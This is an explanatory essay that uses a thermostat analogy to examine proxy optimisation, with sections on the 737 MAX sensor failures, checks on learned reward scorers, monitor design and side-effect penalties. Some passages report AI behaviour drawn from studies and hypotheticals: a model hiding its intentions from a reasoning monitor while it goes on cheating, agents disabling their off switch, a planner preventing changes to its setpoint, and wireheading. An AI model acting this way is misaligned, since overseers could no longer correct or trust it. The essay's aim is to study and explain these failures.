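| True temperature now | 20 | 22 |
| Reading now | 20 | 20 |
| Reading one hour after heating rises to 4 | 21 | 21 |
| Reading two hours after | 21.8 | 21.8 |

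No heating schedule would produce different readings in these rooms. If *z* is raised by 1, *n* lowered by 1 and *d* raised by 1 − *a*, the present reading does not change, because the changes in *z* and *n* cancel. An hour later, the room is warmer than it would otherwise have been by *a* + (1 − *a*) = 1, so the changes cancel again, as they do every hour after that.

Engineers check for this with the observability matrix, which lists how much each successive reading would change if one of the unknowns rose by 1:

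| | Present *z* | *d* | *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading now | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One hour later | *a* | 1 | 1 |
| Two hours later | *a*² | 1 + *a* | 1 |

The determinant is −*a* + *a* = 0 for every *a*, so the matrix is singular and some combination of changes in the unknowns has no effect on the readings. Waiting longer does not help, because every later row is a combination of these three.

If somebody tells the controller what *d* is, two readings are usually enough:

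*n* = (*y*ₜ₊₁ − *a* · *y*ₜ − *u*ₜ − *d*) / (1 − *a*)

With a steady reading of 20, heating of 3 and *d* = 1.4, this gives the correct value, −2. The estimate fails when *a* = 1, as in a water tank that never leaks. If the tank's gauge reads 2 cm too high, it still shows every change in level correctly, so filling and emptying the tank by known amounts can't reveal the error. Values of *a* close to 1 make the estimate sensitive to errors in *d*. An error of 0.1 in *d* shifts the estimate of *n* by 0.5 when *a* is 0.8, but by 10 when *a* is 0.99.

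An error that varies with the heating is easier to find than a constant one. With the thermometer above the radiator, where *y* = *z* + 0.2*u*, the reading jumps as soon as the heater comes on, an hour before the room in this model gets any warmer. An engineer who varies the heating can work out the 0.2 from that jump. A constant error causes no such jump, so the information needed to detect it has to come from outside the loop.

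### Adding thermometers

An accurate second thermometer shows whether the first is wrong, because it reads the true temperature, *z*, and the difference between the two readings is the first thermometer's error, *n*. If the second thermometer has its own error, *m*, the difference is *n* − *m*. A difference of 2 degrees then shows that at least one thermometer is wrong, but not which one.

With three thermometers, a controller can take the middle reading. If they show 20, 20.2 and 27, the middle reading is 20.2, whereas the average is 22.4. This works as long as at most one has failed. If two fail in the same way, the middle reading will come from one of the faulty thermometers.

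Comparing thermometers cannot detect an error they all share, however many there are. Three thermometers on the same warm wall can agree while all reading 2 degrees high. Averaging does not remove the shared error either. If each thermometer has an independent error with a variance of 4, and all of them share another with a variance of 1, the average of *N* readings has an error variance of 1 + 4/*N*, which is 2 for four thermometers and 1.04 for a hundred.

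### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle is too large. The MAX has bigger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward, which made the pilot's control column feel lighter near a stall than regulations allow. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle is high. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains in its review that a false reading from one of the two sensors was enough to activate MCAS.

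Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and mechanics had fitted it to the aircraft the day before. The flight recorder shows that the left and right sensors already disagreed while the plane was on the runway. At one point in the flight, the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one −3.

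MCAS works only with the flaps up, and it began to push the nose down once the crew had retracted them. The captain used a switch to move the stabiliser back. When he released the switch, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again because the reading was still high. This happened more than 20 times in the last six and a half minutes. Lowering the nose reduced the true angle, but the reading was 21 degrees too high, so it could look normal only if the true angle was far below normal.

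Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position, so any movement the pilots did not undo added to the next. The captain countered these movements for about five minutes, and the recorded stabiliser settings stayed between 4.5 and 6.3 units. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The setting fell from 5.4 to 0.3 units in under a minute, and the plane dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

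The false angle also distorted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings. The crew therefore saw warnings that the airspeeds and altitudes disagreed, and the first officer spent much of the flight on the checklist for unreliable airspeed. A warning that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have been more useful, but it worked only on aircraft fitted with an optional angle indicator. The crew of the previous flight had met the same fault and stopped MCAS by switching off the stabiliser's electric trim. After landing, they reported some malfunctions but did not mention switching off the trim.

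The crash of Lion Air Flight 610 had other causes besides a bad sensor. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists reliance on a single sensor as one of nine contributing factors in the Indonesian investigators' report. The investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance, the pilots and a Florida company that supplied a component, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). In March 2019, a false angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX.

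The redesigned MCAS compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and ignores their readings when they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle becomes high, and it stops while the pilots can still control the plane with the column alone. The warning that the sensors disagree is now standard.

Comparing the two sensors does not show which one is right, but it doesn't need to, because pilots can fly the plane without MCAS. A function the plane could not fly without would need a third sensor or some other way to choose between the two. The comparison also misses an error of 4 degrees, or any error that both sensors share. Partly for this reason, the FAA required airlines to test every sensor before the aircraft returned to service, using a fixture that holds the sensor's vane at a known angle, so that an engineer can set *z* and read off *n*.

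### Checking a learned score

A high score from a learned scorer is ambiguous in the same way as a steady thermometer reading. Either the behaviour is good or the scorer overrates it, and the score alone does not show which. Even a scorer that is highly accurate on held-out comparisons can overrate behaviour, because an optimiser may produce behaviour quite unlike anything in those comparisons.

In their robot study, Bakshi and Bose also trained a drawer scorer on camera images. Its held-out accuracy was 87%, against 88% for the original scorer, a difference too small to predict how much worse the image scorer would do under hard search. In those runs, the robot opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 attempts with the image scorer, compared with 11 of 20 with the original.

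Another common check is to train several scorers and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Bakshi and Bose averaged the scores from five scorers, subtracted a penalty for disagreement, and then let the planner search extensively. The table shows the true return.

| Task and labels | One scorer | Five scorers with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer, 500 simulated labels | 504 | 801 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 216 | 261 |
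| Plate, 500 simulated labels | 436 | 406 |

The penalty helped greatly in the first case, where the planner had been exploiting a corner of the workspace outside the training data. The scorers gave different scores there because none had been trained on that region. In the other two cases, all five had learned similar errors from the same labels, so their scores agreed but were wrong.

In those two cases, the scorer's estimates contained a warning that a designer could notice without knowing the true return. Moving from gentle to hard search *lowered* the scorer's estimate of what the robot went on to do, even though the planner was choosing the plans that the scorer rated highest. On the drawer with simulated labels, the scorer's estimate rose sharply while the true return fell, so the same check would have been falsely reassuring. Bakshi and Bose present these two patterns as their interpretation,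 not as proven mechanisms.

New labels on the planner's own behaviour add information that the scorers lack. Even without the disagreement penalty, these labels raised the drawer return under hard search from 504 to 834, though the robot still failed to open the drawer in 2 of 10 runs.

### When the checker shares the mistake

The person who supplies new labels also makes errors. In the robot study, the two researchers each compared 100 pairs of the planner's proposals by eye to calibrate the stopping rule without the simulator's true rankings. The scorer in this case had been trained on labels from one of them.

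| Who calibrated the rule | True return | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| The person who labelled the training data | 574 | 5 of 10 |
| The other researcher | 845 | 10 of 10 |
| The original labeller, with a correction for ties | 822 | 10 of 10 |

Both people called about 70% of the pairs too close to decide. The remaining pairs were the easy ones, and the scorer did better on them than on proposals in general. The correction estimates how much this inflated the agreement.

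Correcting for ties does not remove mistakes that the labeller and the scorer share. Suppose the labeller's mistakes have twice the standard deviation of the true returns, and the scorer has learned to reproduce them exactly. The scorer's correlation with the true return is 0.45, but its correlation with the labeller's judgement is 1. Under the rule, the scorer would appear to have no error, and the planner could search as hard as it was able to. If the scorer were instead compared with a second labeller, whose mistakes were just as large but independent of the first's, the correlation would be 0.2 and the rule would be more cautious than necessary.

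Bakshi and Bose acknowledge that calibration against the scorer's own labeller cannot detect a bias the two share, and they recommend an independent evaluator. In the thermometer example, calibration measures *n* − *m*, which is zero when the errors are equal, however large. Two people may also share a bias, for example if both watch the robot from an angle that hides its gripper.

### Splitting the score into several dimensions

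A monitor can detect little from a single score. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) replace it with several scores and track how the balance among them changes during training. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, on open-ended requests. The model writes eight answers to each request, and a preference model compares every answer with the others along three dimensions learned from data. Roughly, one dimension contrasts helpfulness with wordiness, another factual accuracy with fluency, and the third safety with directness.

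Their method rescales the three sets of scores to the same spread before adding them up, so no dimension can dominate merely because its numbers are larger. The monitor uses the scores before rescaling. It calculates each dimension's share of the variation among the answers, α, and compares the shares with those at the start of training, α₀:

*D* = Σ α log(α/α₀)

If the shares are a third each at the start and later become 80%, 10% and 10%, *D* rises from 0 to 0.46. When *D* exceeds a chosen threshold, a controller reduces the weight of any dimension whose share has grown, raises the weight of the others, and strengthens the penalty for straying from the reference policy. In this example, one possible setting would multiply the weights by 0.45, 1.27 and 1.27. When *D* falls below the threshold, the controller gradually relaxes both the weight changes and the penalty. This holds the balance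 of the dimensions near its starting value while training maximises their weighted sum.

GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained model's answers to a standard set of 805 requests with its own. After a correction for length, the model won 56.5% of the comparisons, while similar training with a single score produced a win rate of 41.9%. The controller made little difference in the first pass through the training data. The win rate was 3.7 percentage points higher with the controller after three passes and 8.7 points higher after five, because models trained without it got worse.

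Setting the threshold very low gave worse results than having no controller. The shares also shift when a model makes a real improvement in one dimension, and an over-sensitive controller undoes that improvement. So *D* is itself a proxy for exploitation, and the method can do without outside measurement only by assuming that the starting balance was healthy. An exploit that raised all three dimensions together would leave the shares unchanged and go unnoticed.

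Umer and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover a quality that the preference model does not represent, and that rescaling amplifies any bias the preference model already has. They do not guarantee that the controller will settle, and they warn that badly chosen settings could make it oscillate. The judge in their evaluation was another language model with known biases, but the trained model did not win by exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers, because its answers were shorter than those from the other reward-based methods.

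### Monitors that become targets

Many developers already track the KL divergence between the model in training and its reference policy. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that this measures how far a model has moved but not in which direction. A model can adopt a flattering tone, for instance, with very little divergence. They also describe a more specific check, which varies an answer's formatting and content separately during training. If the score changes a lot with formatting but hardly at all when the content gets worse, recent gains in the score are suspect.

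A monitor can become less reliable when developers train a model to satisfy it. The survey describes experiments in which a second model read the written reasoning of a model doing programming tasks. This caught cheating more often than looking at the model's actions alone. But when training also rewarded the model for satisfying this monitor, the model learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and went on cheating.

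Suppose a controller uses a heating element to keep a thermometer at 20 degrees while the room is at 5. A second thermometer elsewhere in the room would read 5 and expose the failure immediately. But if the designer then tells the controller to hold both readings at 20, and the controller can easily warm the second thermometer too, both will read 20 while the room stays at 5.

Developers can instead keep the monitor out of the training objective and use it only to reject finished models. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model that cheats, and the monitor passes every honest model but misses one cheating model in ten. About 9% of the models that pass will be cheating models. If the developer repeats the same training until a model passes, the figure is still 9%, because the monitor has not influenced the training. If the developer adjusts the training after each rejection until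 models pass, the adjustments may favour cheating that the monitor misses, and the 9% figure no longer holds.

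## Can human intentions be specified as a reference state?

An outside check can show that a proxy has failed only if somebody can describe the intended state. This is fairly easy for room temperature, because the occupants notice when they are cold. But for most of what people ask of an AI system, nobody has a reference value to compare the result with.

### Who sets the dial

In engineering, an operator outside the loop usually sets the reference value. If 20 degrees proves too warm, the operator turns the thermostat down to 18, and the controller calculates its next tracking error from the new number. Nobody has to rebuild the controller, and nothing in it works against the change.

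The American psychologist William Powers described another source of reference values in perceptual control theory, his 1970s account of human and animal behaviour. He saw an organism as a hierarchy of control loops, in which the output of a higher loop is the reference value of a lower one. When a car drifts to the left, the driver's lane-keeping loop sets a new reference for the position of the hands, and lower loops adjust the muscles to reach it.

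A higher loop can correct a lower one if it has a better measurement. Suppose the thermometer reads 2 degrees low, so the room settles at 22 when the dial is set to 20. Every hour, the occupants turn the dial down by half the difference between the temperature they feel and the 20 degrees they want. The dial goes to 19, 18.5 and 18.25, while the room cools to 21, 20.5 and 20.25. But if the occupants misjudge the temperature, the room again settles at the wrong value. The highest loop also needs a reference, and Powers attributed the most basic references, such as those for the body's chemistry, to inheritance.

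Developers usually set an AI system's reward function before training it. If the function proves wrong, they can write a better one, but the system keeps its old behaviour until they train it again. Suppose a system that plans ahead has the objective of keeping a room at 20 degrees for a year, and it predicts that somebody will change the setting to 18. It can reduce its predicted error by preventing the change. If its objective is to match whatever the dial shows, it can leave the room unheated at 5 degrees and turn the dial to 5, which also eliminates the error. A thermostat does neither, because it responds only to the present error and cannot turn its own dial.

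### What would have happened anyway

A robot told to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because its instructions did not mention the vase. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone. Designers have therefore tried to use the world itself as a reference, by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance from the baseline state)

The weight β sets how much the penalty counts. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baseline states in small grid worlds. One of its distance measures, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states. This measure gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

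The simplest baseline is the starting state. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored, so an agent penalized for such changes took the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty mostly did not interfere.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to stop a customer from eating sushi off a conveyor belt, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But in another test, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. After the agent took the vase off and collected the points, it kept receiving penalties because the vase was broken in the baseline, so it put the vase back on the belt.

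Krakovna and colleagues preferred a stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The rescue then incurs a penalty only once, when it earns the reward, and the agent leaves the vase in safety. This baseline avoided both failures in the tests. It requires predicting later consequences, since a vase dropped from a tall building is still intact one step later. It also depends on how doing nothing is defined. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so using this baseline would not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car.

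Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) reversed the recommendation. In its example, an agent leaves a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Opening the door incurs a penalty for the predicted breakage, whether or not the agent closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close it. In a baseline that runs from the start, the agent never leaves home and the vase stays intact, so closing the door reduces the penalty.

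Going back to the earlier baseline can also restore the incentive to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Closing the door and returning the vase both undo an earlier action, and the baseline doesn't specify which of them the owner wants. The designer has to specify that in the task reward, for example by giving 5 points for every step the vase spends off the belt instead of 50 points once. If the penalty is 1 point per step, leaving the vase in safety then earns a net 4 points per step.

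The 2020 method also replaces the distance with a reward for being able to do other tasks later. Suppose a future task would take *n* steps from the agent's present state and *n*′ steps from the baseline state. In a world without chance events, it contributes

γ^max(*n*, *n*′)

where γ is a discount factor below one. With γ = 0.9, a task of arranging flowers in a vase five steps away contributes 0.59. It contributes nothing if the agent has broken the vase. A task involving the sushi also contributes nothing if the customer eats it in the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. In the tests, adding the baseline cut interference with the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode for an approximate version of the method. In the largest puzzle, the same version still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

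The choice of baseline remains unsettled. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline because it penalises an action's effects only once and does not penalise inaction.

The baseline also affected whether an agent let itself be stopped. In a 2018 test where the agent could disable its off switch, every penalty based on the starting state prevented this. With the inaction baseline, penalties for any change in the agent's options also prevented it, but penalties for *losing* options led the agent to disable the switch. The one exception was a version that counted every irreversible change equally. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalising every change can also hold an agent back from improving things.

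As Krakovna and colleagues explain, a baseline represents what happens by default, which may be bad. It separates the agent's effects from everyone else's, but it doesn't describe what people want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a baseline more modestly, as a threshold for harm. The baseline is the value people can expect if nobody deploys the system, and anything lower counts as detrimental.

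If a robot knocks over a vase, the outcome falls below this threshold but is not a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the orthogonal value. This is the expected value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a random sequence of states. It is usually far below the baseline because people have arranged the world to suit themselves and evolution has adapted them to it, for instance to breathe air with oxygen. If the baseline is worth 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, an outcome worth 20 means that four fifths of those benefits have been lost. Comparing outcomes with the baseline can reveal such a loss, but holding the world at the baseline would also prevent improvements.

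### Inferring intentions from behaviour

People reveal some of what they want through their actions. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues proposed in 2016, models this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows at the start what it depends on. The robot has to learn this by watching the person, who may act partly to teach it.

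A robot that is unsure of its objective has a reason to accept correction. Suppose it estimates that an action is worth 1 unit to its owner, with Gaussian uncertainty of standard deviation 2. Acting at once is worth 1 unit on average. If the robot asks first, and the owner blocks the action whenever it would do harm, the average rises to 1.40. With a standard deviation of 0.2, however, asking adds only about a hundred-millionth of a unit, so even a tiny loss from asking would outweigh the benefit.

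The robot therefore needs to be unsure when it is wrong, and a bad model of the person can prevent this. Suppose somebody likes a room at 20 degrees but complains only when it is 2 degrees too cold. In the robot's model, people complain as soon as the room is colder than they like. If the complaints come at 18 degrees on average, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 1 degree, a hundred of them give an estimate of 18 with a standard error of 0.1. The robot holds the room at 18 and has almost no reason to ask whether that is right.

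Here the model of the person biases the robot's estimate of their intention, just as a thermometer that reads 2 degrees low biases a temperature measurement. More data removes the random variation but leaves the bias, because the complaints fit a person who prefers 18 degrees and complains at once just as well as one who prefers 20 and complains late. To tell them apart, the robot needs other evidence about how people behave, such as an accurate answer to a direct question.

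### Writing intentions down

Developers of language models also describe the behaviour they want in words. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution for its model Claude, and people or other models can judge answers against these texts. A text can cover far more of the reference state than a number. Its writers can request a comfortable room, add a reminder about damp and draughts, and revise the text when they find an omission.

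The controller still acts on a reading, which is now the judge's verdict. If the text specifies comfort, the judge has to decide what is comfortable. If it specifies 20 degrees, the judge has an easier task but will pass a stuffy room at that temperature. Adding conditions helps only where the judge can check them. In the mathematics test described earlier, even a judge with the correct answers gave high ratings to bad answers.

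Writers also find it hard to put their own preferences into a text. Marklund and colleagues call this specification uncertainty. They assume that people could specify their preferences given enough time, but are uncertain which specification is right when time is short. This assumption is optimistic for cases nobody has thought about yet, where people may have no settled preference to write down.

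### The argument against proxies

If every description of an intention is incomplete, any optimiser that uses one is optimising a proxy. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that optimising a proxy is bad in the long run. He starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which maximising a proxy with limited resources drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, and reasons that if this outcome is bad, so is maximising the proxy.

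Neth disagrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about when optimizing a proxy that omits some features is bad. He thinks their condition, which involves closed and bounded sets, is too weak because it guarantees a loss only if omitted features can fall far enough. He also thinks it is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest value, although proxies can fail under those too. He proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance, which requires that at least one omitted feature is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present.

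In Neth's example, utility is *x* + *y*, neither feature can be negative, and feasible states satisfy 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best state has both features at 3.32, giving a utility of 6.64. Maximising *x* alone leads to *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, giving a utility of 4.25. Actual Balance holds for somebody who starts with both features at 3 and loses 1.75, but not for somebody who starts with both at 2 and gains 0.25.

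The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on Actual Balance, which already assumes that losing the omitted feature entirely would be worse than the status quo. This is plausible for an objective that omits people's health, but much less so for one that omits a minor convenience. The argument also concerns the end of the optimisation process. Neth accepts that a proxy can improve things in the short run, and that using one may be fine if nobody optimises too hard.

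One reply Neth considers is that a system with consistent preferences maximises its utility without anyone writing a formula. He answers that consistent preferences can still be terrible, and that learning people's preferences seems no easier than constructing a proxy. Another reply is to keep changing the proxy, but doing this optimally still requires measuring the omitted features.

The best reply is what Neth calls "chill optimization", in which people maximise the proxy until they notice that things are getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. Suppose both features start at 2, and people raise *x* and leave *y* alone as long as they can. At *x* = 4 the total reaches 6, and any further increase in *x* lowers it. If they stop there, they gain 2 units instead of 0.25.

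If people notice the fall only when *x* reaches 4.2, the total has already dropped to 4.90 and more than half the gain is gone. Neth points out that the effects of optimisation may be delayed, that utility may fall for unrelated reasons, and that an AI system might not let itself be switched off. Even so, the reply shows that an incomplete objective need not be disastrous if people can observe the direction of change and act on it in time.

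### Choosing a rocket and steering one

Stopping is easier when the optimiser is still comparing designs than when it has already changed the world. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes these two kinds of optimisation. A selection process can evaluate any option and then try another, and only its final choice matters. A control process, such as Demski's example of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path, and each correction affects what it can do next.

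Demski does not formally define selection and control, and many systems combine them. A chess program is a controller because it has to play one game well, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible moves. The search is only as good as its model of the game, while the controller's success depends on what happens in the real game.

David Manheim, who helped classify Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, argued in the same forum debate that these mechanisms matter differently in selection and control. He considered selection especially vulnerable to noise and extreme options. For example, a search for an efficient spacecraft route might choose one that passes close enough to the sun to kill the crew. In control, he worried more about irreversible changes to the system, because a controller cannot return to the start. Selection can have this problem too, for example if engineers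 test so many rockets that the debris endangers later tests.

The design with the best test score probably owes part of that score to lucky noise in the measurement. A slow thermostat doesn't have this bias because it responds to each reading as it comes, so high and low errors average out.

One participant suggested applying Goodhart's law only to selection, perhaps with an exception for causal failures. A search has an explicit score to compare with the designer's aim, whereas a controller's goal may be only an observer's interpretation of its behaviour. The participant soon backed away from the suggestion, and the room example suggests why. The occupants determine the intended temperature, so there is a target error whether or not the controller represents any goal.

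The participant also doubted whether wireheading fits any of the four mechanisms. In wireheading, a system takes control of its own reward signal, as when the controller with a heating element warmed only its thermometer. It is best classed as a causal failure, because the action changes the link between the reading and the intended state. Wireheading requires control because something has to act on the sensor. Search makes it more likely by finding that shortcut among many possible actions. A search process that runs candidate programs can tamper with its score if a program can reach the scoring code, while one that only compares finished designs on paper cannot.

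### Intentions that are not states

People often care how a result comes about. A pupil who copies the answers and one who works them out may hand in identical papers, so both satisfy a reference state that describes only the finished paper. A designer can include the history in the state, for example by adding a record of the pupil's working. Marklund and colleagues use preferences over whole sequences of states, which can also reflect the process, but their formula adds up a reward for each state, so a difference in process counts only if it appears in at least one state. The designer must then measure that difference, and a pupil can copy the working too.

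People also disagree about the intended state. Suppose three occupants want the room at 18, 19 and 26 degrees. Minimising the sum of their squared errors gives the average, 21, while minimising the sum of the absolute errors gives the median, 19. Temperature measurements cannot settle which rule is fairer. The rule also affects what people report. If the controller uses the average, the third occupant can get 26 degrees by claiming to want 41, but exaggerating does not move the median. Neth's model does not address this problem because it assumes a correct way to weigh different people's interests.

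Preferences can change while the controller is running, and the controller may cause the change. Suppose a room's occupants prefer 20 degrees, but each week their preferred temperature moves a tenth of the way towards the actual one. If the room stays at 15, the gap shrinks from 5 degrees to 0.6 in twenty weeks without any heating. A controller that minimises the final gap with the least heating could therefore leave them cold until they got used to it. Fixing the reference at their original preference would prevent this, but it would ignore an occupant who had come to like a cooler room for reasons of her own. The dial setting could be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing the occupants' reasons.
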